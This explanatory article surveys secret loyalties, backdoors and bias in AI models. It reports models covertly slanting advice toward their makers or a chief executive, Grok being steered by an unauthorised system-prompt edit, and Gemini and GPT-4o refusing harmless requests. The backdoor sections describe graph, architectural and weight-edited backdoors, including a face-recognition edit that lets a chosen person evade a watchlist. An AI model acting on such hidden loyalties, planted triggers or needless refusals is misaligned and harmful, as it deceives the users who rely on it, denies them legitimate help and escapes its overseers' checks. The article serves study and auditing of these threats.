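A secret loyalty is broader than a slant on one topic, which changes what a model writes about that topic. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tests whether auditors can find such loyalties and defines them as objectives that favour a particular actor and become active under a private condition. The condition could be a topic, a kind of user or a situation, and the resulting behaviour could be an action or an opinion.

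Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a capable model, widely used in government or business, might covertly serve one person or state. A model that writes software or advises officials could do far more for that person or state than a model that only praises them.

Favouritism alone does not prove that someone planted a loyalty. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) asked eight leading models from different laboratories for investment advice for a fictional company, in 5,757 trials. The models had a document showing that the chief executive's bonus depended on reaching a profit target, and the researchers varied whether the company was on course to reach it. The advice shifted towards the executive's personal interest, often presented as objective business advice, although nobody had told the models to protect the bonus.

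Models may also favour the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and used other models to rate how favourable each answer was. They then estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated their own maker, allowing for differences between models and stories. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means wholly favourable answers about the maker and wholly unfavourable ones about the other companies.

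Estimated favouritism was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant favouritism. At each of the four companies with an effect, the newest and most capable model showed the least favouritism, though such models may be better at recognising a test.

Biases this small are hard to notice in a single conversation, and the experiment does not show what caused them. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or might have produced the bias incidentally, for example by including employees' writing in the training data. The bias might also have some other cause. Only the first explanation would make it a planted bias.

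### Two cases in deployed systems

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a confirmed case of deliberate steering through a system prompt. On 14 May 2025, it repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

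xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that an "unauthorised modification" had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The company promised tighter review of prompt changes and constant monitoring. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI also began publishing the prompts.

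xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Finke and Casper report that the earlier change was directed against sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

Users noticed the May instruction within hours because it affected conversations on unrelated subjects. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, fewer people would have seen its effects, and each reply would have looked more like an ordinary opinion.

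Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, discusses Grok alongside a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, but the evidence about intent is very different for the two models. The security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added details to the system prompt about who the code was for, which had no bearing on the tasks. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that, without such details, the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. This rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code.

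CrowdStrike tested the downloadable model directly, which rules out a filter in DeepSeek's app as the cause. A language model judged the security of the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person also graded. The evidence for any single phrase is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Each combination of details had 250 answers. If the baseline had the same number, the increase for Tibet is only about 2.2 standard errors, and about three of the 121 combinations would be expected to differ that much by chance. The pattern across several politically sensitive names is stronger evidence, because random differences would not be concentrated in those names.

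DeepSeek's intent is unknown, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the company trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Deliberately slanting the model's political answers to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with negative qualities, with worse code as an unintended result. Testing this explanation would probably require DeepSeek's training data or internal records.

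## Rules in weights, code and filters that exclude an answer

An exclusion rule is any mechanism that stops a model from giving a particular answer, class or name. It removes the answer altogether, so readers can't judge it as they could a slanted one. The rule can be in the software around the model, in the step that chooses an output, in the computation graph or in the weights. Anyone who can read the surrounding code can find a filter there, but a rule in the weights can be harder to find because it may be only a few numbers among millions.

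### Blocklists and output filters

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words or phrases. Ordinary software checks each question or answer against the list and, if it finds a match, deletes the text, shows a stock message or ends the conversation. A more elaborate filter uses a second model, trained to recognise a category such as instructions for making weapons, and blocks any answer that scores above a threshold. In both cases the main model may well have produced the forbidden answer, but the user does not see it.

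In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It began an answer, stopped at the name and showed an error message. Users soon found other names with the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley, an American law professor; and Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again.

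OpenAI probably blocked the other names as a protective measure. Hood had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery case that he had helped to expose. Ars Technica reported that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's interface for developers, which suggests that a filter in ChatGPT blocked them and that the model itself could produce them. The filter was crude because it affected everyone who shared a listed name and could interrupt ChatGPT's work on a document that contained one.

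### Masking a score before the model chooses

A classifier or language model gives each possible output a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of output i is

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

A mask replaces the score of a forbidden output with minus infinity, which makes its term in the formula zero. The remaining outputs then share all the probability. The table shows this for three possible answers.

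| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Probability after masking the first | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

The second answer is still 2.72 times as likely as the third, and the probabilities still add up to 1. Someone who sees only the last row cannot tell that the model preferred another answer. The model also appears fairly confident in an answer that it originally gave less than a one-in-four chance. A masked model gives a different answer fluently, without the visible error that a blocked name produced in ChatGPT.

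A milder version lowers the score without removing the answer. Subtracting 2 from the first score reduces that answer's probability from 0.665 to 0.212 and makes the second answer the most likely. Programmers use both versions for harmless purposes, such as making a model produce only valid code or only legal chess moves.

Masks are less precise in language models, which choose one token at a time. A surname may consist of several tokens that also occur in other words. Masking one of them also interferes with writing those words, and the model may still produce the name with a different spelling.

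### Conditions in the computation graph

A logical backdoor puts the condition into the model file itself, whereas a filter or mask acts on the model's output from outside. In *ShadowLogic*, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) describe how their team at the security company HiddenLayer added such conditions to three finished models without retraining them.

In one test, the company changed an image classifier so that it always replaced the label "German shepherd" with "Pomeranian". The change required no mark in the picture, and the classifier could no longer answer "German shepherd". The company also altered an object detector of a kind common in smart cameras so that it stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was in view, and a small language model so that it wrote a fixed sentence after a certain keyword. It demonstrated these changes on a handful of inputs and published no error rates.

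Wickens and colleagues state that the conditions persist through fine-tuning, but give no figures. Childress and colleagues say that ShadowLogic also survives full retraining, although HiddenLayer's article reports no such test. A later paper of the same name, *ShadowLogic* (2025), cites work by Ring and Divyanshu in which conditions in the graph survived fine-tuning or pruning (removing parts that contribute little). It also points out that the condition is in the exported model file, so the software that runs the file can be completely sound.

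In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues tested a branch in the network's design, as did Langford and colleagues, whose retraining experiment was described earlier. They added the branch to an image classifier, which an honest user then trained. The branch adds almost nothing to the calculation on clean images, but when the trigger is present it adds a value large enough to outweigh everything else. Because the branch causes hardly any errors on clean training data, training puts little pressure on the weights to counteract it.

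On images of everyday objects in ten categories, this classifier correctly labelled 80.2% of clean images and 10.0% of triggered ones, no better than guessing. The researchers then discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture on photographs of celebrities. In their examples, the new model labelled every triggered photograph as the actor Will Smith. Retraining removed conventional backdoors in the weights, as it had in the earlier experiment.

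The basic version makes the model give a wrong answer, but the attacker can't choose which one. A variant allowed that choice, but it needed an unusual output layer that a reviewer could spot more easily. However, Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

They also report that a commercial scanner has flagged possible architectural backdoors in models on the public site Hugging Face. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these suspected backdoors can be activated, so none is a confirmed attack.

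### Conditions built into the weights

A condition can also be stored in the weights without an extra branch, because a single artificial neuron can perform elementary logic. The textbook threshold neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If each input is 0 or 1, the following settings give the three basic logical operations.

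| Operation | Weights | Threshold | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 and 1 | 1.5 | both inputs are 1 |
| OR | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | at least one input is 1 |
| NOT | −1 | −0.5 | the input is 0 |

Feeding one neuron's output into another builds longer conditions. For example, a NOT neuron followed by an AND neuron can express "the application carries a mark and the applicant is not an existing customer". Neurons connected this way can express any finite combination of yes-or-no conditions. Someone who knows which condition they want can set the weights directly, so the model does not have to learn it from examples.

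A trained network is harder to edit by hand because its signals are rarely clean zeros and ones, and changing a weight may damage its normal work. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) nevertheless edited backdoors directly into trained image classifiers. In tests on four image datasets and four network designs, the backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points. The method needed only 50 to 250 sample images and no access to the original training data, so checking that data would not reveal the backdoor.

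Researchers disagree about how long such edits last. Hong and colleagues still measured success rates of 88–100% after five further passes through clean data, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that a handcrafted backdoor disappeared after a single pass. The first test continued training on the same task, while the second moved a classifier from German to Belgian traffic signs, which probably changed the weights more. The second team's backdoor was also weaker to begin with.

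| Where the rule is | After fine-tuning | After retraining every weight |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or mask outside the model | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Computation graph (Wickens and colleagues) | Said to survive, no figures | No test published |
| Network design (Bober-Irizar and colleagues) | Survived | Survived |
| Weights, edited by hand | Survived in one study, vanished in another | Removed |
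| Weights, learned from poisoned data | Weakened gradually | Removed |

### A face-recognition system that fails on chosen people

Edits to weights can also single out individuals. A face-recognition system typically compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) edited the weights of a widely used system so that it almost never output "same person" for someone they had chosen. The person's own face was the trigger, without any added mark, glasses or make-up.

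The researchers altered a face recognition system to hide one celebrity at a time, and repeated the test for ten celebrities. The altered system classified two photographs of the hidden celebrity as different people in 97.0–98.3% of comparisons. Its accuracy on a standard test of other people's faces was between 99.25% and 99.38%, compared with 99.35% before the change. When the researchers hid all ten celebrities in one system, its accuracy on everyone else was 98.87%.

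The change could also work in reverse. A system altered to confuse the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson judged them to be the same person in 98.5% of comparisons. This type of edit was less reliable when the system had been set up to distinguish people who look alike, with average success rates of 68% and 77% for its two versions.

The safety consequences are serious because these systems control access and search for suspects. A person on a watchlist could walk past an airport camera without triggering an alert, and police could not automatically link sightings of them on different streets. Someone whose face the system confuses with another person's could use that person's passport at an automated border gate. A routine accuracy test would miss both problems unless it happened to include the affected people.

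A watchlist with many photographs of each person would offer some protection. If each comparison independently had a 2.5% chance of a match, ten stored photographs would give about a 22% chance of at least one match. The real figure could be lower, since a photograph that fails against one stored picture may be likely to fail against the others. The experiments used one system and mostly photographs from the internet. Zehavi and colleagues report no such edit in a system in use.

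### Answers that can never win

A model can also be unable to choose an answer even though nobody wrote a rule against it. The last layer of many models has a list of weights, called a weight vector, for each possible answer. The layer scores an answer by multiplying each weight by the matching feature computed from the input and adding the results. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that some arrangements of these vectors prevent an answer from ever getting the highest score.

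Suppose that there are two features and four answers with these weight vectors:

- A: (3, 0)
- B: (0, 3)
- C: (−3, −3)
- D: (0, 0)

Plotted as points, A, B and C form a triangle, called their convex hull, and D lies inside it. D is the average of the other three vectors, so its score is always the average of their scores and cannot exceed the highest of them. No input can therefore make D the sole winner. If the features are 1 and 1, for instance, the scores are 3, 3, −6 and 0. If the model picks its output at random according to the probabilities, D can still appear, but its probability never exceeds one in four.

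The layer may also add a constant to each score, and a large enough constant could give D the highest score. Demeter and colleagues found that the constants in the model they examined were too small to matter much. In their smallest language model, the highest probability that each word ever reached averaged 0.004% for the 500 best words they classified as inside the hull, compared with 44.3% for the 500 best words outside it. The effect weakened as the vectors gained dimensions, because more dimensions leave more room outside the hull.

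*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) presents an exact test that takes the constants into account. The test found no such tokens in seven widely used language models, but did find some in 13 of 143 translation models, all from one collection. Nearly all the affected tokens were rare fragments or noise that a translation could do without.

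The practical harm in these models was therefore small, but Grivas and colleagues warn that the same effect could exclude an underrepresented group from a model's outputs, since rare items are the most likely to be affected. An inspector would find no blocklist, mask or added branch. The geometry would not show whether the exclusion was deliberate either, because some known poisoning attacks exploit the same weakness.

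*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general limit on long outputs from transformers, the design behind most current language models. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, a transformer can distinguish only a finite number of prompts of a given length. If it could distinguish 1,000 prompts, had a vocabulary of ten tokens and always picked the most likely next token, it could produce at most 1,000 of the 10,000 possible four-token sequences. The share of possible sequences it can produce shrinks exponentially as they get longer. This limit has little bearing on a short name, but it means that a model's failure to reproduce a long text is poor evidence of a ban.

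### Political refusals in Chinese models

Chinese chatbots are the clearest large-scale example of deliberate exclusion, and some of the rules behind it are public. Under a 2024 standard from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, providers should keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. They should also keep at least 500 test questions that the model is meant to refuse, and check that it refuses at least 95% of them. The model should refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions, which it is meant to answer.

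In January 2025, the testing company Promptfoo put 1,360 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to DeepSeek-R1, which refused about 85% of them. In 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu reported a broader comparison using 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third, while the American GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. The two rates for DeepSeek are not directly comparable because Promptfoo chose topics it expected to be censored.

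DeepSeek's answers are restricted by more than one mechanism. Early in 2025, users of its app saw it write an answer on a sensitive subject and then replace it with a message that the matter was beyond its scope, as an output filter would. The downloadable model has no such filter, but it also refuses some requests. CrowdStrike, which found the insecure code described earlier, reported that this model declined about 45% of programming requests said to be for Falun Gong.

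Censored training data could explain why a model knows little about an event or describes it wrongly, but a stock refusal looks more like something developers trained the model to produce. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Learned refusals of this kind are evidently easier to remove than a branch built into the network's design.

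### Safety practice or hidden censorship

The same mechanism can block a recipe for nerve gas or the name of a massacre, so whether an exclusion is acceptable depends less on the technique than on what the operator withholds, for whose benefit, and whether users can find out.

Blocking detailed help with weapons is ordinary safety practice. The operator can announce the category and tell users when it has refused, while keeping the exact list secret because publishing it would help people get round it. The names blocked in ChatGPT are a harder case. Preventing false accusations is a reasonable aim, and a public list would draw attention to the people it was meant to protect. But OpenAI could have explained that the list existed and how people who share a listed name could complain. Instead, users had to work out from error messages that there was a list.

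An exclusion becomes hidden censorship when it withholds lawful information on a public matter to protect a government, company or person, and users have no way of knowing. The instruction that steered Grok away from sources critical of Musk and Trump fits this description. Refusals by Chinese models are also censorship, but they are only partly hidden because the general rules are published and users can see the refusal. A silent mask or an answer that omits an event would be harder to notice than the Grok instruction or a refusal.

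A company can fairly defend a rule that applies evenly by arguing that it may decide what its product discusses, and that a cooking assistant that declines all political questions censors nobody. This defence is much weaker if the assistant will discuss protests in every country except one. A user can check this by asking the same question about several countries.

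## Favouring a group through thresholds, ranking rules and rewritten prompts

An operator can also use an explicit rule to increase a group's share of favourable outcomes. Unlike a planted trigger that offsets a learned bias, such a rule is easy to read and check, and its effect on each person is often simple to work out.

Suppose an employer's model scores 100 applicants in each of two groups, and everyone above a single cut-off gets a job. The cut-off selects 20 people from group B and 40 from group A, a ratio of 0.5. The employer would prefer 30 from each group and could use any of three methods to get closer to that.

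| Method | What goes in | What changes | When it needs people's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Past cases with their outcomes | How much each case counts in training | During training |
| Separate cut-offs | A score for each applicant, and usually past outcomes | The score needed for selection | At every decision |
| Re-ranking | A scored list and a target share for each group | The order of the list | For every list |

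### Reweighting training examples

Reweighting multiplies each training example's error by a number, so that some examples influence the model more than others. A common formula gives each combination of group and outcome the weight

(people in the group × people with the outcome) / (all people × people in the group with that outcome)

If the employer's training data consists of 200 past decisions, with the same 40 hires from group A and 20 from group B, each hired person in group A gets a weight of 100 × 60 / (200 × 40) = 0.75, and each hired person in group B gets 1.5. The weighted number of hires is then 30 in both groups, and the model is less likely to learn to associate group B with rejection.

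The finished model does not need any applicant's group as an input. But the weights balance only the past data, so the model may still select unequal numbers of new applicants from each group if the groups differ in other ways that affect the score.

Sometimes the developer causes the imbalance. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering violent and sexual pictures out of an image generator's training data sometimes led the generator to produce more images of men and fewer of women. OpenAI then had to correct for the filter's effect.

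### Separate cut-offs for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes leaving the model unchanged and adjusting only the decisions based on its scores. It rejects equal selection rates as a goal because an employer could achieve them by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other.

Their main proposal, equal opportunity, requires the same true positive rate in each group. The operator takes past cases with known scores, groups and outcomes, and calculates each group's true positive rate at every possible cut-off. For any target rate, this gives one cut-off per group. The operator then chooses the target rate that gives the lowest total loss from errors.

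Equalized odds also requires equal true negative rates, and a single cut-off per group often cannot meet both requirements. Hardt and colleagues solve this by giving a group two cut-offs. The system accepts everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one and decides the cases in between by lottery. Two people in the same group with the same score can therefore get different results.

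The employer in the example has a simpler aim and only needs to raise group A's cut-off and lower group B's until it selects 30 people from each group. The ten group B applicants ranked 21st to 30th in their group then gain a job, the ten group A applicants ranked 31st to 40th in theirs lose one, and the other 180 applicants get the same result as before.

Whether the employer ends up with better staff depends on whether the scores measured merit equally well in both groups. The table compares two possibilities in which the scores rank people correctly within each group.

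| | Scores accurate for both groups | Group B's scores too low |
|---|---|---|
| People who can do the job | 40 in A, 20 in B | 30 in A, 30 in B |
| Capable people hired with one cut-off | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Capable people hired with separate cut-offs | 50 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Equalized odds gap with one cut-off | 0 | 0.24 |
| Equalized odds gap with separate cut-offs | 0.19 | 0 |

The new cut-offs replace ten people from group A with ten from group B. If the scores were accurate, the ten from group A can do the job and the ten from group B cannot. The reverse is true if group B's scores were too low. The employer sees the same figures, 40 and 20, in both cases.

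Even complete records of people's outcomes may not be enough to determine whether a score is fair. Hardt and colleagues constructed two lending scenarios with identical statistics for scores, groups and repayment. In one, the most accurate score depends partly on the applicant's group, or on a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it depends only on something like income, which directly affects repayment. Many people would call the first score discriminatory and the second fair, but a test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes must produce the same result for both. To tell them apart, an auditor has to know what the inputs mean and how they affect repayment.

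A fairness rule can also work against the group it seems meant to help. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) used statistics on FICO scores, the most common US credit scores, to make lending decisions equally reliable for Black and White borrowers. When the only aim was accuracy, 91% of approved White borrowers and 79% of approved Black borrowers would repay. The fairness rule made both figures 91%, and overall accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 86.8%. But the share of refused Black applicants who would have repaid rose from 13% to 23%. These figures imply that the rule lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by roughly 15 percentage points. The rule also needed more than a simple cut-off for the White group.

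### Re-ranking a list

A recruiter searching a database may read only the first page of the ranked results. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn reordered such results in its tool for recruiters. For a group with target share p, the first k places should include at least p × k of its members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. This applies to every value of k, so the system cannot meet the target by putting one group at the bottom.

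The software fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

Suppose the target is 40% women, and the best six candidates are men with scores of 95, 94, 93 and 91 and women with scores of 90 and 85. Ranked by score, both women come last. The rule requires one woman in the first three places and two in the first five, which gives this order:

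| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by score | Man, 95 | Man, 94 | Man, 93 | Man, 91 | Woman, 90 | Woman, 85 |
| Re-ranked | Man, 95 | Man, 94 | Woman, 90 | Man, 93 | Woman, 85 | Man, 91 |

The man who scored 91 falls from fourth to sixth, so a recruiter who stops reading after five names will not reach him.

For each search, LinkedIn set the target to the gender balance among everyone who met the recruiter's criteria, rather than to equal numbers of men and women. It inferred members' gender, so a wrong inference could move someone in the wrong direction. The simple rule described here always works with up to three groups. With four or more, two groups can need the same place in the list to meet their minimums, and the software can give it to only one.

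In 2018 LinkedIn tested the system for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked lists. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The more under-represented gender typically had about 77% of its target share in the top 100 results before the change and about 99% afterwards. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, which suggests that re-ranking did not make the lists less useful to recruiters. LinkedIn introduced the system for all users of the tool. Geyik and colleagues did not report whether more women received messages or got jobs.

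LinkedIn later distinguished more firmly between correcting its models and designing its products. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) say that a model's scores should mean the same thing for every group and that corrections to the model should not include affirmative action. They treat re-ranking towards a target share as part of product design, where staff can study its effects on users. One reason is that models change over time, and a preference built into a model could have unintended effects if nobody monitors it. They would use demographic data to correct a model only as a last resort.

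### Rewriting prompts for image generators

An image generator trained on internet pictures may draw nearly every firefighter as a white man. The operator can counteract this without retraining the model by using prompt rewriting, in which software changes the user's request before it reaches the model. For example, the software might change "a firefighter" to "a female firefighter" in some requests. It needs a rule for deciding which requests to change, but no information about real people.

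In 2022 OpenAI announced a change of this general kind to its image generator DALL·E 2. According to *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applies "at the system level" when a request describes a person without specifying race or gender. After the change, users in the company's tests were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the underlying percentages, but if the figure compares two shares of users, at most about 8% said so before the change.

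OpenAI's announcement does not mention rewriting prompts, but users found signs of it. A news report reposted by the AI Incident Database describes DALL·E 2 images containing text that nobody had requested. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt. The likely explanation is that OpenAI's software added words to the prompts and the model sometimes drew them.

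Google's chatbot Gemini showed how such a correction can go wrong. In February 2024 it produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to generate images of white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes for the image generator's errors. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning involved rewriting prompts, training the model or both.

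A rule that ignores context overshoots because it makes the same correction whether or not there is an error. Suppose software randomly adds "male" or "female" to every request that mentions a person without stating their sex. If the model previously drew men in 90% of its pictures of doctors, the rule brings that down to about 50%. But if someone asks for a sixteenth-century pope, the model was already right to draw a man every time, and the rule makes about half of the pictures false. The condition OpenAI described, that a request does not specify race or gender, has the same weakness. "A German soldier in 1943" specifies neither, but the date and place make some answers far more likely than others.

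A better rule would have to account for what a request implies as well as what it states. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* asks whether changing prompts is enough, or whether developers need to address the lack of diversity in their training data.

### Over-correction in hiring tests

Developers also train language models not to discriminate, and recent hiring tests suggest that this training can overshoot in a similar way. These tests usually give a model pairs of applications that differ only in a name or a stated characteristic. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed 14 models 24,024 such pairs for real US job adverts. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with typically Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names,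 by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so the evidence that the bias reversed over time is weak. The direction of bias in newer models is better established. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected 22 gender biases across six models and three tasks, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. It suggested over-correction in safety training as a possible cause and noted that a clean test would compare the same model before and after that training.

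*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten pairs of models in this way. One model in each pair had learned only from ordinary text, and the other had also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms. Post-training made the advantage for women and for Black applicants about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled applicants about two and a half times as large.

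The post-trained models also gave qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as much weight, so part of the increase may reflect greater sensitivity to everything in an application, not a specific preference for certain groups. Wang and colleagues also compared the models with human employers in earlier experiments. The table shows how much more or less often each group received a positive response than otherwise identical applicants.

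| | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black applicants, compared with White | 32% less | 9% more |
| Disabled applicants, compared with non-disabled | 41% less | 6% less |

Disabled applicants did not benefit as they should have if safety training simply made models favour every disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their study whose data is fully public. In the safety examples, material supporting equal standing for disabled people was 34% less common than such material about gender and 40% less common than such material about race. This fits with safety training correcting for some groups more than others, but the evidence comes from one model family. The study does not show that any developer meant to favour women or Black applicants,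 so the preference may be a side effect rather than a planted bias.

Telling a model to be fair has had inconsistent results. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that anti-bias instructions nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps in simple tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description or a requirement to accept only the top 10%, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the instructions. The gaps always favoured Black and female applicants, even after the researchers removed diversity language from one company's description.

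Other tests produced different failures:

- Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on Japanese CVs. Women scored 0.162 points higher than identical men on a ten-point scale. An instruction to ignore names and gender left a gap of 0.137, and the reduction was not statistically significant.
- In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), women were 14.46% more likely than identical men to be hired across all models. With one prompt meant to reduce bias, LLaMA 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men.
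- *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) found a model that favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones. Two anti-bias instructions more than doubled its measured bias in hiring.

The last result shows that newer models do not always favour minorities, and that an instruction can strengthen the old bias against them as well as the reversed bias in their favour.

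The wording of a job advert can affect a model's ratings as much as the instruction does. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate how well jobs suited equally qualified candidates. When the adverts used inclusive language, White candidates averaged 7.16 out of ten and the other groups between 8.26 and 8.45. When the adverts used exclusionary phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", scores fell for everyone, to 6.16 for White candidates and between 6.25 and 6.69 for the others. The exclusionary wording lowered non-White candidates' scores most, mainly by removing the advantage that the inclusive wording had given them.

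Asking a model to explain itself does not reliably reduce or reveal bias either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs and found that asking for reasons tended to increase bias. Karvonen and Marks checked the explanations of models with a measured gap between groups and found none that mentioned race or gender.

Removing information that reveals an applicant's group works better than asking a model to ignore it. When Hoffstedde and colleagues deleted applicants' names, nearly all of the gender gap disappeared. But GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the CVs in which a placeholder had replaced the name. Other details can also reveal an applicant's group, and the models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured applicants who listed a historically Black college.

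Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' internal activity. They located the patterns that distinguished Black from White and male from female applicants, and set them to a neutral midpoint as the models ran. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, which employers normally lack when they rent a model over the internet.

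Fine-tuning can also reduce a gap without reversing it, at least when the training targets that gap directly. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) studied models that gave lower scores to candidates who hedged their answers with phrases such as "I think". Fine-tuning reduced the average difference by 65.8%, compared with about 10.5% for an instruction. Because the experiment concerned hedging, it is only indirect evidence that the same training would reduce gaps by race or sex.

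## Planted triggers used to reduce bias, mark ownership and check data

The techniques used to plant harmful backdoors also have beneficial uses. A planted trigger can offset a bias that a model learned from its data, help a company prove that it built a model, show that a dataset under-represents a group, or help a chatbot keep refusing dangerous requests.

### Cancelling a learned bias with a planted one

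Planted marks swayed image classifiers about as much as a person's sex or age did, so Wu and colleagues concluded that a mark could serve as a counter-bias, a planted bias that cancels a learned one. Their main example is a classifier that predicts whether a face in the CelebA photographs is labeled "attractive". More women than men have that label, so an ordinary classifier learns to treat being male as evidence against it.

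Suppose there are 1,000 photographs with the label, 200 of them of men, and 1,000 without it, 600 of them of men. The method has five steps:

1. Measure how sex is distributed across the labels. Men make up 20% of the photographs with the label and 60% of those without it.
2. Add a mark to every photograph in the same proportions. A random 20% of the photographs with the label and 60% of the others get a red mark, whatever the person's sex, and the rest get a blue one. A red mark is now exactly as strong a sign of the label's absence as being male is.
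3. Train a model, the "teacher", on the marked photographs. It learns to rely on both sex and the marks.
4. Give each person the mark that pulls the other way, which is blue for men and red for women.
5. Train a second model, the "student", to reproduce the teacher's answers from step 4 when it sees the same photographs without marks.

The table shows how many people in each combination have the label after step 2.

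| | Red mark | Blue mark |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 of 400 (10%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Women | 160 of 400 (40%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |

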